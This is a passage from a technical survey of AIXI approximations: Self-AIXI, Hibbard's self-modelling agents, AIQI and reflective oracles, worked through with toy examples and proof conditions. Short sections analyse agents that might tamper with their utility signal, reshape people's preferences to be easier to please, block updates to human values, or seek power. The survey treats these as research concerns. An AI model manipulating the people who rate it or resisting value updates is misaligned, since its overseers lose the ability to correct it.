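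This check detects when a sample has become too thin. Unlike Hutter's VA(p), it doesn't establish that an estimate of future reward is not too high. The networks predict the agent's inputs and are not policies, so they don't output estimates of their own value. In this respect the design resembles Hutter's bounded mixture more than AIXItl.

The networks predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. To plan, the agent samples continuations of the whole sequence of actions and percepts, groups them by their first action and takes the action whose group has the highest average reward. The later actions in each sample are the networks' predictions of what the agent will do, given its history. Because it groups samples by first action, the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world, as Joint AIXI does. An action it has stopped taking will rarely appear in the samples, so the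 agent has few or no samples from which to estimate that action's value.

Di Franco left the experiments to a second part. He notes that the space to be sampled grows exponentially with the size of the network, and so does the computation needed to maintain the sample. The method therefore still has an exponential factor like AIXItl's 2^l, although he hopes to limit it by building large networks from small modules.

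### Successors since 2022

Later work in this line has mostly enlarged the class of environments. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) lets the context trees branch on logical statements about the history, such as whether an infection rate exceeds some level, instead of only on recent bits. The agent learned to use quarantine and vaccination against a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people. It was not optimal, and kept taking a reward penalty for vaccinations that no longer had any effect.

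This agent also keeps its search tree and value estimates for its whole life, which it can do because it has few abstract states. As a result, it needs far fewer simulations per decision. When a simulation reaches a familiar state, estimates from earlier searches can guide it, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW might already be choosing moves at random by that point. Those estimates may be out of date if the agent has since improved its model of the environment.

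In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) let the agent accept new environment models from a human operator while it runs. They call the resulting agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, the richest direct approximation of AIXI known at the time. In tests that introduced a new model every 4,000 steps, it did far better than two older methods in a taxi task and the epidemic task. In rock-paper-scissors, it was less stable than one of them but eventually played optimally.

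DynamicHedgeAIXI has a different stand-in for its later self. Each model comes with its own policy for the later steps, approximated by tree search, and the agent averages the resulting values over the models. In effect it assumes that after the present action it will behave as if it knew which model was right. The toy problem from the first section, in which left pays 1 with probability 0.6 and right either always or never, shows what this can do. If each environment is a separate model with its best policy, the calculation is:

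| First action | Generous | Barren | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Right | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 1.3 |

The agent goes left, expecting 1.4. Going left teaches it nothing, so it goes left again and earns 1.2 on average. Expectimax would have gone right and earned 1.3 on average. This stand-in makes the agent undervalue information because the value estimate is calculated as if the agent will have that information anyway. A random stand-in also leads to undervaluing information, but because random actions don't use it. The convergence theorem for DynamicHedgeAIXI doesn't rule out such cases, because it compares the agent's value estimate with the value of the best model's own policy, not with the reward the agent collects.

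*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adapts the same agent, with slight changes, to environments that contain several agents.

MC-AIXI-CTW is still used as a benchmark. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) compares it with an agent that uses CTW to predict its own returns and does no search. In rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, the agent without search collected more reward for the same computing time. Kim and Lee allowed MC-AIXI-CTW 200 simulations per decision, or 40 in the grid, and stopped it after 10,000 cycles. But Veness and colleagues had needed 5,000 simulations for near-optimal rock-paper-scissors and five million cycles for near-optimal poker.

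## Self-AIXI: learning to predict one's own actions

When MC-AIXI-CTW learned to predict its own moves, it used the predictions only beyond the edge of its search tree. An agent can also drop the tree and rely on such predictions for every action after the present one. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues defined such an agent, Self-AIXI, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). They wanted a theory for a method that was already successful in game-playing programs such as MuZero. These programs train a policy to predict the moves their search selects, so that the results of the search are not lost after each move.

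### Two mixtures and one maximum

Self-AIXI predicts percepts with a mixture ξ over environments, as AIXI does. It predicts its own actions with a second mixture, ζ, whose hypotheses are policies:

ζ(a | H) = Σ ω(π | H) · π(a | H), summed over all policies π in a class P

Here ω(π | H) is the weight of policy π after history H. Whenever the agent takes an action a, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

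new weight of π = old weight of π · π(a | H) / ζ(a | H)

A policy gains weight if it gave the agent's action a higher probability than the mixture did. The agent thus learns about itself from its actions, without looking at its own program.

To choose an action, it calculates Q(H, a) for each candidate a. This is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes a now, ξ supplies all percepts and ζ supplies all later actions. It then takes the action with the highest value:

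aₖ = argmax_a Q(H, a)

This is the only maximum in the definition. By the agent's own estimate, the chosen action is at least as good as letting ζ choose. The action then becomes part of the history, so ζ learns to predict the slightly better behaviour, and later estimates assume that the agent will act better in the future. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds that ζ can predict further improvements from the pattern in earlier ones.

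### Four decisions in a two-room game

Suppose an agent knows the rules of a game with two rooms. In the first room, going left gives a reward of 0.6 and ends the round, while going right gives no reward and leads to the second room. In the second room, going right gives a reward of 1, going left gives 0, and either move ends the round. The agent counts only rewards from the current round.

The agent has two candidate policies for itself, each with weight ½. In the second room, the steady policy goes right with probability 0.9 and the shaky policy with probability 0.1. In the first room, both policies go either way with probability ½. The second round happens to start in the second room.

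| Decision | Room | Weight of steady | Value of left | Value of right | Action | New weight of steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | left | 0.5 |
| 2 | second | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | right | 0.9 |
| 3 | first | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.82 | right | 0.9 |
| 4 | second | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | right | 0.988 |

At first, the agent expects to go right in the second room only half the time, so it stays out. In the second round it ends up in that room anyway and, knowing the rules, goes right and gets the reward of 1. The steady policy gave this action probability 0.9 and the shaky one gave it 0.1, so their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Going right in the first room is now worth 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82, and the agent changes its decision. Expectimax would have gone right at the start, because its second maximum values the second room by the correct move there.

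The agent always goes right in the second room and earns 1, but its estimate will never rise above 0.9. Neither candidate policy describes the agent exactly.

### What sampling can replace

Because the later maxima are gone, Q is a plain average over possible futures, and the agent can estimate it by sampling. For each sample, it alternately draws percepts from ξ and actions from ζ, starting with a percept, until it reaches the horizon, then adds up the rewards. If values lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 0.05²), or about 740, independent samples are enough for their average to be within 0.05 of the true value with 95% confidence. That number does not depend on the horizon or on how many actions and percepts there are. In the 4 × 4 grid, whose planning tree has about 69 billion paths, 740 samples for each of the four actions take roughly 36,000 simulated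 cycles.

Sampling can overestimate an action's value when the agent must still take maxima over later actions. Suppose two later actions each give a reward of 1 with probability ½, and the agent samples each once. At least one sample gives 1 in three cases out of four, so the higher result averages 0.75, although each action is worth only 0.5. To remove this bias, the agent needs a good estimate at every point where it takes a maximum, and the number of such points grows with the tree.

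The 740 samples estimate how well the agent will do if it behaves as ζ predicts. If ζ is a poor self-model, the estimate is accurate for the predicted behavior but not for what the agent will actually do. In the first decision of the two-room game, more samples would only have confirmed the value of 0.5.

Each sampled action also requires a prediction from ζ. Calculating ζ naively requires running every policy in the class, so for programs of up to l bits the computation time again includes a factor of 2^l. Catt and colleagues hope for a shortcut like that of context-tree weighting. For the largest classes, ξ and Self-AIXI remain uncomputable whatever method is used.

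### The argument that it approaches AIXI

The main theorem is that Self-AIXI performs as well as AIXI in the long run. Each of the proof's four steps can be quantified.

1. **ζ learns to predict the agent.** Suppose the agent's own policy is in the class P with weight 1/1000, and that it is deterministic. Then ζ always gives the agent's whole sequence of actions a probability of at least 1/1000, so it can give the action that actually follows a probability of ½ or less no more than nine times. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins from 1962 goes further. Along the histories the agent produces, ζ's predictions for its entire future behaviour converge to the truth.

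2. **The one-step improvement vanishes.** Taking the best action now and following ζ afterwards is at least as good as following ζ throughout. Following Self-AIXI's policy throughout is at least as good again, since it improves on ζ in later cycles too. As ζ comes to predict the agent, the lowest and highest of these three values meet, which leaves no room for an improvement in a single step. (Catt and colleagues treat the upper two values as equal, but the proof needs only the inequality.)

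3. **Small improvements in one step mean a small distance from the best policy.** Call the difference between AIXI's value and ζ's value the gap, and the remaining one-step improvement β. The gap now is at most β plus γ times the gap in the next cycle, where γ is the discount factor. But this next gap is the one after whichever action makes it largest, and the agent may never take that action. The proof therefore assumes that the expected gap after the worst action is at most 1 + α times the expected gap after the agent's own action, with 1 + α below 1/γ. The gap then cannot exceed β / (1 − γ(1 + α)). With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, that is about 18 times β.

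4. **The result carries over from ξ to the real environment.** If the real environment has weight w in ξ, the expected gap there is at most 1/w times the expected gap under ξ. For a weight of 2^(−20), this factor is about a million. It does not stop the gap from shrinking to zero, but it may delay the moment when the guarantee says anything useful.

The theorem compares values as ξ estimates them. To compare the rewards the two agents would actually collect, Catt and colleagues must also assume that ξ learns to predict what would happen if AIXI took over from Self-AIXI. They also prove that if some policy can become optimal in every environment of a class, Self-AIXI does too, provided that ζ's value does not fall behind the values of the policies that achieve this. They had not found an interesting class that satisfies all the assumptions of this theorem.

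The main result requires that the agent's policy belong to the agent's own class P and be "sensible off-policy", the paper's term for the assumption in step 3.

### Can the agent belong to its own policy class?

The first condition looks circular because the agent's policy depends on ζ, a sum over P, and P has to contain that policy. If P contains all programs of up to l bits that take up to t steps, then computing ζ can take up to 2^l · t steps, so the agent falls outside P, just as AIXItl falls outside its own list of candidates. If P contains all computable policies, ζ is in general not computable, so there is no reason to expect a policy built from it to be in P. Catt and colleagues remark that such a ζ can represent policy evaluation and improvement within itself, but this does not make Self-AIXI's policy computable.

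In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) object that the theorem depends on this condition, but Catt and colleagues did not construct a class that meets it. Wyeth and colleagues construct one using reflective oracles.

A simpler way exists if we ignore how hard the policies are to compute. Catt and colleagues mention that one can always add ξ to its own class of environments. This changes nothing, because mixing ξ with ξ gives ξ. Adding the agent's policy to P, however, does change ζ, which might change the agent's policy, so that the policy just added would no longer be the agent's.

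Their definitions imply that this does not happen, although they do not work it out. Let S be the agent's policy before the addition, and suppose S is deterministic. If the agent considers an action S would not take, the weight of S falls to zero and the action's value does not change. The value of the action S would take rises or stays the same, because continuing with S is at least as good as continuing with the old mixture. The agent therefore chooses the same action as before, and S is still its policy, so one addition is enough and the agent never has to simulate itself.

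This makes the first condition easy to satisfy and therefore weak. In the two-room game, if no round ever starts in the second room, the agent goes left every time and earns 0.6, when it could earn 1. Adding this policy to the candidates lets ζ predict the agent perfectly, but the agent still goes left every time.

A better policy can be just as self-confirming. Suppose the third candidate goes right in both rooms and has weight ½, while steady and shaky have ¼ each. If the agent considers going right, the third candidate's weight rises to ⅔, because that policy predicted going right. Right is then worth ⅔ · 1 + ⅓ · 0.5 = 0.83, so the agent goes right, as predicted. Lattimore and Hutter's agent that could not decide when to collect its reward also had two equilibria. Requiring a self-prediction to be true therefore does not determine which true prediction the agent should adopt.

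In these calculations, the action under consideration changes the weights. One formula in the original paper uses the weights from before the action. Wyeth and colleagues think this was probably not intended, since it is inconsistent with the rest of the paper, but it can change an action's value. Suppose the policy that goes left in the first room (and would go right in the second) has weight ½, and steady and shaky have ¼ each. With the old weights, going right is worth ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.75 and the agent does it, so the policy added to the class is not the agent's policy. With the updated weights, going right is worth 0.5, because the agent infers that it cannot be following the policy that goes left. In decision theory's terms, the agent using the old weights is causal, since it treats its present choice as free, and the agent using the updated weights is evidential, since it treats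 the choice as a sign of what it will do next.

### Rooms the agent never enters

The agent that always goes left meets every requirement of the proof except the one in step 3. It predicts itself perfectly, and no single action improves on its policy by its own estimate. But ζ expects only half the available reward in the second room and, like the player who always opened with B in the four-move game, the agent never finds out that it would do better. (The theorem uses geometric discounting. With γ = 0.9, the agent behaves in the same way if an idle cycle follows each left turn, so that all rounds are equally long.)

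Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI is sensible off-policy except in some exotic classes of environments. The two-room game is not exotic, but it has very few candidate policies, so it does not refute the conjecture for rich policy classes. It does show that whether Self-AIXI is sensible off-policy depends on P and its weights as well as on the class of environments. A rich class contains some policies that go right in the second room and others that go left. If the agent has never been in that room, its history may give it little basis for choosing between them, in which case the initial weights determine which it favors. Wyeth and colleagues call the sensible off-policy condition technical and slightly unnatural, and report that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policy and environment classes.

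Kim and Lee replace the condition with exploration. Their version of Self-AIXI takes a uniformly random action with a small probability τ and otherwise chooses as before. With τ = 0.1 and two actions, an agent that prefers left in the first room still goes right 5% of the time. Once in the second room, it goes right 95% of the time. As ζ learns this, the value of going right in the first room rises towards 0.95, and the agent starts to prefer right there.

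The proof uses the fact that such an agent gives every action a probability of at least τ divided by the number of actions. In this example, any particular sequence of n actions has a probability of at least 1 in 20ⁿ, so ζ's prediction error on an unusual sequence can be as much as about 20ⁿ times the average error. For a sequence of five actions, that factor is 3.2 million. Because the average error tends to zero, the error on a sequence of any fixed length does too, but the theorem does not specify how quickly.

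Permanent exploration also permanently lowers the agent's performance. Following the proof through gives a final loss of at most 2τ / (1 − γ) on a scale from 0 to 1. To keep this bound below 0.1 with γ = 0.9, the agent must explore in fewer than one cycle in 200. In return, the guarantee covers the true environment and holds with probability 1. Kim and Lee cite a theorem of Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can have this guarantee for losses below ¼.

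Exploration removes only one of the two conditions, because the agent's policy still has to be in its own class. Catt and colleagues had deliberately avoided guarantees this strong. They cite a result that agents which satisfy them are certain to die, because an agent that never stops trying things will eventually try something fatal. This does no harm in a game that restarts after every round. But where mistakes are irreversible, it may be better to rely on the conjecture that Kim and Lee avoided than on the exploration they used instead.

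### The experiments

Catt and colleagues tested self-prediction with two versions of MC-AIXI-CTW. Both ran 500 simulations for each decision and differed only in how they chose rollout actions beyond the search tree. The baseline chose them at random, while MC-Self-AIXI drew them from a second context-tree model that had learned to predict the outcomes of the agent's own searches.

Each agent had a single run of 10,000 cycles in each of five environments. In cycle n it took a random action with probability 0.2 · 0.999ⁿ, which adds up to about 200 random actions per run. The table gives the average reward per cycle over the last 2,000 cycles:

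| Environment | Random rollouts | Self-predicted rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

The self-predicting agent did better in the first three environments. Catt and colleagues found no significant difference in the other two, which they describe as easier. (The poker scores are on a different scale from the 0.06 that Veness and colleagues reported.)

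The gains are large, but they are weak evidence for Self-AIXI. Both agents still search a tree and choose actions inside it by a rule that favours high values, whereas the definition of Self-AIXI uses a single maximum instead. The experiment tests a learned rollout policy, which Veness and colleagues had already tested in a preliminary way. With only one run per environment, we can't tell how much the scores vary by chance. The agents also had equal numbers of simulations rather than equal time, and predicting a rollout action takes longer than picking one at random.

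The baseline's results are surprisingly poor. Catt and colleagues attribute the difference between the agents to limited data and computation, and say that the baseline can also play optimally with more of both. That explanation fits the Tiger task, where Veness and colleagues had used 25,000 simulations, but not the cheese maze, where their agent had averaged 1.28 after only 2,500 cycles with the same 500 simulations. The earlier agent may have done better because it explored more during training. If so, the self-model helped partly by making up for too little exploration in the baseline.

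The five environments did not include Extended Tiger, which would have been a more informative test because random rollouts had hurt performance most there in the earlier experiments.

### One model for the self and another for the world

ζ learns from the actions in the history, whatever caused them. This would help the robot in the irradiated room. With suitable policies in its class, a Self-AIXI robot would learn that it usually presses the wrong button there, and it would stay outside. The convergence theorem does not cover this robot, since the theorem assumes that the agent's recorded actions are the ones it chose. Here that is fortunate, because convergence to AIXI would send the robot back in.

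The same design is less suited to a world that contains a copy of the agent. Wyeth and Hutter point out that Self-AIXI treats agent and environment as independent, because it weights each pair of policy and environment by the product of their separate weights. The agent therefore learns nothing about the copy by learning about itself. If the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, Self-AIXI has to find it once in ζ and again in ξ as part of the environment, for a combined weight of about 2^(−2000). A single hypothesis about the whole history could describe the policy once and use it twice, for a weight of about 2^(−1000). Joint AIXI has such hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter consider it more general.

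Catt and colleagues see the separation as an advantage for safety, because one can examine the agent's model of itself independently of its model of the world. This holds when the self-model ζ is an explicit mixture over policies. They concede that if a black-box predictor replaces ζ, the self-model is no longer transparent and the theorems no longer apply.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, connect the self-model to a different question, whether such agents seek power. An agent's empowerment is the largest amount of information its actions can carry about its future, so it is high where different actions lead to recognisably different results. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI's choice of action:

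Q(H, a) − λ · ln(π\*(a | H) / ζ(a | H))

Here π\* is the optimal policy, and λ = 0 gives the original agent. They show that an approximate measure, variational empowerment, equals true empowerment minus the divergence between π\* and ζ. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π\* and the divergence disappears. They conclude that a universal agent maximizes empowerment and would seek power even when this brings no immediate reward.

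The conclusion does not follow from the equation. When the divergence disappears, the approximate measure equals true empowerment, but true empowerment need not rise. An agent locked in a cell where its actions have no effect has zero empowerment, even if it learns to predict itself perfectly.

The added term contains the optimal policy π\*, which the agent does not know and could find only by the planning that Self-AIXI was meant to avoid. The term also steers the agent away from that policy if λ is positive, as the definition requires. Suppose π\* takes an action with probability 0.9 and ζ takes it with probability 0.5. The term lowers that action's score by 0.59λ and raises the score of the alternative, which π\* takes with probability 0.1, by 1.61λ. A later passage makes λ negative, which would reverse the effect. Hayashi and Takahashi ran no experiments and describe their results as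 primarily conceptual.

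## Predicting one's own returns instead of one's own actions

To estimate the value of an action, Self-AIXI has to generate possible futures one percept and one action at a time. An agent that instead learns to predict the total reward following an action can skip these steps and needs no description of its later self.

*Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (Bill Hibbard, 2014) proposed such a design for agents that can improve their own hardware. A limited agent can only approximate expectimax, and better hardware would improve the approximation. But to evaluate an upgrade by planning, the agent would have to use its current resources to work out what it would compute with greater ones. This simulation would be slow, and the environment would keep changing while it ran.

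This problem arises only for limited agents. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) proves that an agent never changes its policy if it can calculate its plans exactly, the environment can affect it only through percepts, and it accepts only strict improvements.

### Past returns as observations

In Hibbard's framework, a utility between 0 and 1 takes the place of the reward. Let uᵢ be the utility in cycle i and γ the discount factor. In the present cycle t, the agent goes back over its history and gives each past action aᵢ a value (his equation 6):

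ov(i) = (uᵢ + γ · uᵢ₊₁ + … + γ^(t−i) · uₜ) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

Suppose three cycles have brought utilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and γ = 0.5. The discounted sum for the first action is 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.4 + 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.6. Dividing by 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 gives about 0.69. The division compensates for the cycles that have not happened yet. For example, a constant utility of 1 would add up to 1.75 over three cycles and to 2 over an infinite future, and 1.75 / 0.875 = 2.

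The values of recent actions are unreliable because the agent estimates them from only a few utilities. The third action gets a value of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, as if the utility would stay at 0.8 forever. If the next utility is 0, the agent revises the value to 0.8 / 0.75, or about 1.07.

The agent adds each value to the observation from the same cycle. It then looks for the program q that best explains the extended history h′ (equation 7):

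q = argmax P(h′ | q) · 2^(−l(q))

Here P(h′ | q) is the probability that q assigns to the recorded observations and values, given the actions. The agent chooses a program over one that is 10 bits shorter only if the longer program makes the record more than 1,024 times as probable. Hibbard allows only programs with finite memory, so the search for q always ends, but the resources it needs grow exponentially with the length of the history. The method therefore simplifies planning but not learning, and a real agent would have to approximate q.

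Finally, the agent uses q to predict the value that it will record for its next action (equation 8):

v(a) = Σ r · (probability that q gives to r as the value of action a), summed over all possible values r

If q predicts a value of 0.5 with probability 0.25 and 1.5 with probability 0.75, the action's expected value, v(a), is 1.25. The agent takes the action with the highest v(a).

### What an upgrade is worth

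Equation 8 covers only the next action, without assumptions about who or what will choose the later ones. Each recorded utility came from the agent as it was at the time, even if by then it had more memory, new code or a broken sensor. Hibbard's agent can therefore evaluate changes to itself.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 has upgraded its hardware twice. Each upgrade cost it one cycle without utility and then raised its utility by 0.1 per cycle, and a long time passed between upgrades:

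| Utility per cycle before the upgrade | Value of ordinary actions | Value of upgrading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.4 (now) | 4.0 | 4.5 (predicted) |

A short program that adds 0.1 per upgrade fits both earlier cases and predicts 4.5 for the next one, so the agent upgrades again without knowing what it will compute on the new hardware. Hibbard's *self modeling and motivated value selection* (2015) quotes a similar example from an email by Benja Fallenstein, who points out that a model far too small to simulate the real world could still learn such a relationship.

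Hibbard's own example is chess. Diogo Ferreira found an approximate relationship between a chess program's search depth and its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. One can use it to predict how well an improved program will play before anyone builds it. If each extra move of depth has so far added, say, about 70 points, a program that searches one move deeper should score about 60% against the current one. Like the upgrade table, this prediction is an extrapolation, and it fails if the next improvement is of a different kind.

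The agent would learn to avoid damage in the same way. The irradiated robot would find that entering the dangerous room had led to low returns, so it would stay outside.

The record can also show that an opponent is predicting the agent. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match. If the opponent predicts every choice, heads and tails both have values near 0. Hibbard therefore adds a further action, "choose at random", and records its value without recording which side came up. If the opponent cannot see the agent's source of random numbers, the agent wins half the games with this action and can learn to prefer it without modelling the opponent.

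### The record of an earlier self

Past returns depend on how the agent acted when it earned them, which may have been worse than how it acts now. Suppose an agent plays many rounds of the toy problem from the first section, and each round is equally likely to use the generous or the barren environment. While the agent flips a coin for its second action, rounds that start with right earn 1.05 on average and rounds that start with left earn 1.15. Once it chooses the second action well, starting with right earns 1.3 on average and starting with left earns 1.2, so right becomes the better start.

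An agent that averages its whole record would keep going left until more than half of the rounds came from its improved self. If it has stopped going right, it will compare an old average of 1.05 with a new one of 1.2 and never learn what going right would return now. Hibbard's agent isn't restricted to averages, since q can contain a trend, as in the upgrade table, but the agent needs several examples to find one.

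The agent has no record of the results of a change it has never tried. The program q still predicts a value for such a change, but the prediction depends on which program happened to be the shortest good explanation of the agent's other records. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, hopes that the preference for short programs will help, because it favours a single explanation for the agent's own improvements and those it observes in other agents.

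His book also proposes a three-stage training period. At first the agent only observes, while other, safe agents act in its place. Then its designers force upgrades, damage, self-protection and random choices on it, so it can learn their effects. It chooses its own actions only in the last stage. The training gives the agent examples of repairable damage, but it can't learn from its own record what happens after damage it doesn't survive.

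### Utility that depends on the model

An agent that receives its utility as a signal might tamper with the signal, so Hibbard prefers to calculate utility from the agent's learned model of the world. This makes his equations circular, because the recorded values depend on the utilities, the utilities depend on the model, and the model is the program that best explains the recorded values. He avoids this by calculating utility with the model from an earlier cycle. That model is based on fewer observations, so its utilities may be less accurate.

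In the book, the calculation simulates people and has them rate what happened. The agent could then raise its utility by changing people to be easier to please. Hibbard considers having people as they are at one moment rate the whole history, so that such changes would not affect the recorded values. But the agent's definition moves that moment forward as people's values develop, while the agent would choose its actions as if the moment stayed fixed. The agent might then have a reason to stop the updates.

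He therefore lets people as they were just before each action rate its results. If people as they are later would rate the same results more highly, the agent records a value of 0 for the action. For example, if the earlier people rate the results 0.5 and the later people rate them 0.9, the action gets 0. The strictest version of this test rejects an action after any such increase. A weaker version uses the average difference, so it would accept differences of 0.1, −0.2 and −0.1, which the strictest version rejects because of the 0.1.

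The test compares people before and after an action, but it does not establish that the action changed them. If people come to like something for unrelated reasons, the strict version gives 0 even to harmless actions that brought that thing about. Hibbard raises a different doubt, which is that the test applies only to past actions. Whether the agent avoids similar actions in the future depends on how well its model generalizes. He finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent will avoid them, and suggests estimating the probability instead.

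### Estimating returns with a compressor

Hibbard ran no experiments with his agent, but a related method worked on video games at about the same time. In *Compress and Control* (2014), Veness, Bellemare and colleagues wanted to avoid simulating the future because a learned model's errors compound. A model that predicts each cycle correctly 99% of the time has only about a 50% chance of predicting 66 cycles in a row correctly.

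Their method turns the prediction around. Instead of asking which return will follow a state s and an action a, it asks how typical s is of the states in which a led to each return z. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the return:

P(z | s, a) = P(s | z, a) · P(z | a) / Σ P(s | z′, a) · P(z′ | a), summed over all possible returns z′

Any compression program can supply P(s | z, a), because a code of n bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−n). Suppose going right has led to a return of 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. A compressor trained on the states that led to 1 encodes the present state in 3 bits, and one trained on the states that led to 0 needs 5 bits. The probability of a return of 1 is then (0.4 · 1/8) / (0.4 · 1/8 + 0.6 · 1/32), or about 0.73.

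Veness and colleagues prove that the estimated values converge to the true ones if the two learned distributions do. They assume finitely many states, an agent that can fully observe the current state, and a fixed policy. The policy is no longer fixed once the agent uses the estimates to improve its choices, so the theorem covers evaluating a policy but not learning a better one. In Atari games, they still found the estimates accurate enough to control play effectively, even with three kinds of models that were all too limited to describe the games perfectly.

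### Q-induction

Kim and Lee removed both the restriction to observable states and the fixed policy. They describe their agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), as the first that uses no model of the environment and is proven near-optimal in general environments. Its hypotheses, called return-predictors, assign a probability to each possible return given a history and an action.

AIQI takes the discounted sum of rewards over H cycles, scales it to lie between 0 and 1, and rounds it down to one of M levels. With γ = 0.5 and H = 3, rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 have a discounted sum of 0.6, which is multiplied by 0.5 to give 0.3 and rounded down to 0.25 if there are four levels. For each action, a mixture over return-predictors assigns a probability to each level. The agent takes the action with the highest expected return, except that with a small probability τ it picks one at random.

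A return is known only after H cycles, so the agent cannot insert one after every action in its history. Hibbard does insert a value for every action, but his equations then allow a misleading shortcut that he does not discuss. In the example with utilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the first action's sum before division is 0.6, so the second action's sum must be (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.8, whatever that action was. Apart from rounding, a program can calculate every recorded value after the first this way, without learning anything about the effects of actions. For the next action, the program calculates (0.8 − 0.8) / 0.5 = 0, whichever action the agent considers.

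AIQI leaves enough space between returns to prevent this. With H = 3, one predictor receives the returns from cycles 1, 4 and 7, a second receives those from cycles 2, 5 and 8, and a third receives those from cycles 3, 6 and 9. In cycle 10, the agent uses the first predictor. The return from cycle 7 covers the rewards of cycles 7 to 9, all of which the agent has already received.

Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen distance ε of the best possible, with probability 1. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, their formulas require returns over 66 cycles, at least 1,000 levels, and random exploration in at most one cycle in 1,000. The proof also requires extra space between returns, which raises the number of separate predictors to at least 104. With 104 predictors, each receives a new return only once every 104 cycles, and the theorem gives no figure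 for how many returns the agent needs.

The guarantee also assumes that the return-predictors include the correct one for AIQI's own behaviour. That behaviour depends on the mixture, so AIQI has a circularity similar to the one in Self-AIXI's policy class, even though it does not predict its own actions. Hibbard sees no circularity in his own design, because a limited agent learns only an approximate model of itself. An approximate model is enough for the agent to be well defined, but it does not guarantee that the agent's predictions become accurate.

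Kim and Lee also show that AIQI can choose the wrong move when it learns from a record of another player's game. Their example resembles the four-move game, in which four correct moves earn 1 and a safe first move earns 0.3. If the earlier player completed the correct sequence only 15% of the time, AIQI learns that starting it is worth 0.15 and chooses the safe move. AIXI would start the sequence because it plans its own later moves. AIQI can correct the mistake only by acting and exploring for itself.

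The agent without search that earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time was an approximation of AIQI. Kim and Lee ran it with much looser settings than the theorem requires, using 9 or 13 levels and no extra space between returns. For each decision in the 4 × 4 grid, the agent needed only 52 probabilities, one for each combination of four actions and 13 levels. But it learned for 100,000 cycles, while MC-AIXI-CTW learned for only 5,000. Using more experience to reduce computation makes sense in a simulated game, where cycles are easy to run, but it may be a bad choice for a robot.

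## Reflective oracles: a consistent self-prediction without endless simulation

The convergence proofs for Self-AIXI and AIQI both assume that the agent's own behaviour is among its hypotheses. A reflective oracle makes it possible to meet this condition. It is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Its answers only have to be consistent, meaning they are still correct after every program has acted on them. The oracle doesn't find these answers by running the programs.

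### The oracle's question

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider programs that can flip coins and put questions to an oracle. A question consists of a program M and a fraction p: is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p? The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no, according to these rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it always answers 1.
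- If the probability is less than p, it always answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, and it may choose between them at random.

A contrarian program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the contrarian outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is 1, the contrarian always outputs 0, so the oracle should have answered 0. If x is 0, the contrarian always outputs 1, so the oracle should have answered 1. If x is strictly between 0 and 1, the rules require the contrarian to output 1 with probability exactly ½, so x must be ½. The only consistent answer is therefore a fair coin flip, which remains fair when the contrarian reverses it.

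If the threshold is 0.7 instead of ½, the same reasoning gives x = 0.3. The oracle then answers 1 in 30% of cases, and the contrarian outputs 1 in the other 70%.

Other programs allow several consistent answers. If a program makes the same query and outputs the oracle's answer, the oracle can consistently answer 1, answer 0, or flip a fair coin. Many reflective oracles therefore exist, and they differ on queries like this one, just as Lattimore and Hutter's agent had two equilibria.

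An agent can estimate the probability that a program outputs 1 by querying the oracle instead of running the program. Each query asks whether the probability is above the midpoint of the remaining interval. If the probability is 0.3, the oracle answers no for ½, yes for ¼, no for ⅜, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to an interval of width 1/1024, even if the program would take a trillion steps to run.

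Some programs may never output anything. Suppose one outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and runs forever with probability 0.3. The oracle treats the program as if it output 1 with some probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and 0 otherwise. Theorists call this completing the program's probabilities. Completion removes the missing probability that made AIXI's mixture hard to compute and impaired Joint AIXI's predictions.

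### Why consistent answers exist

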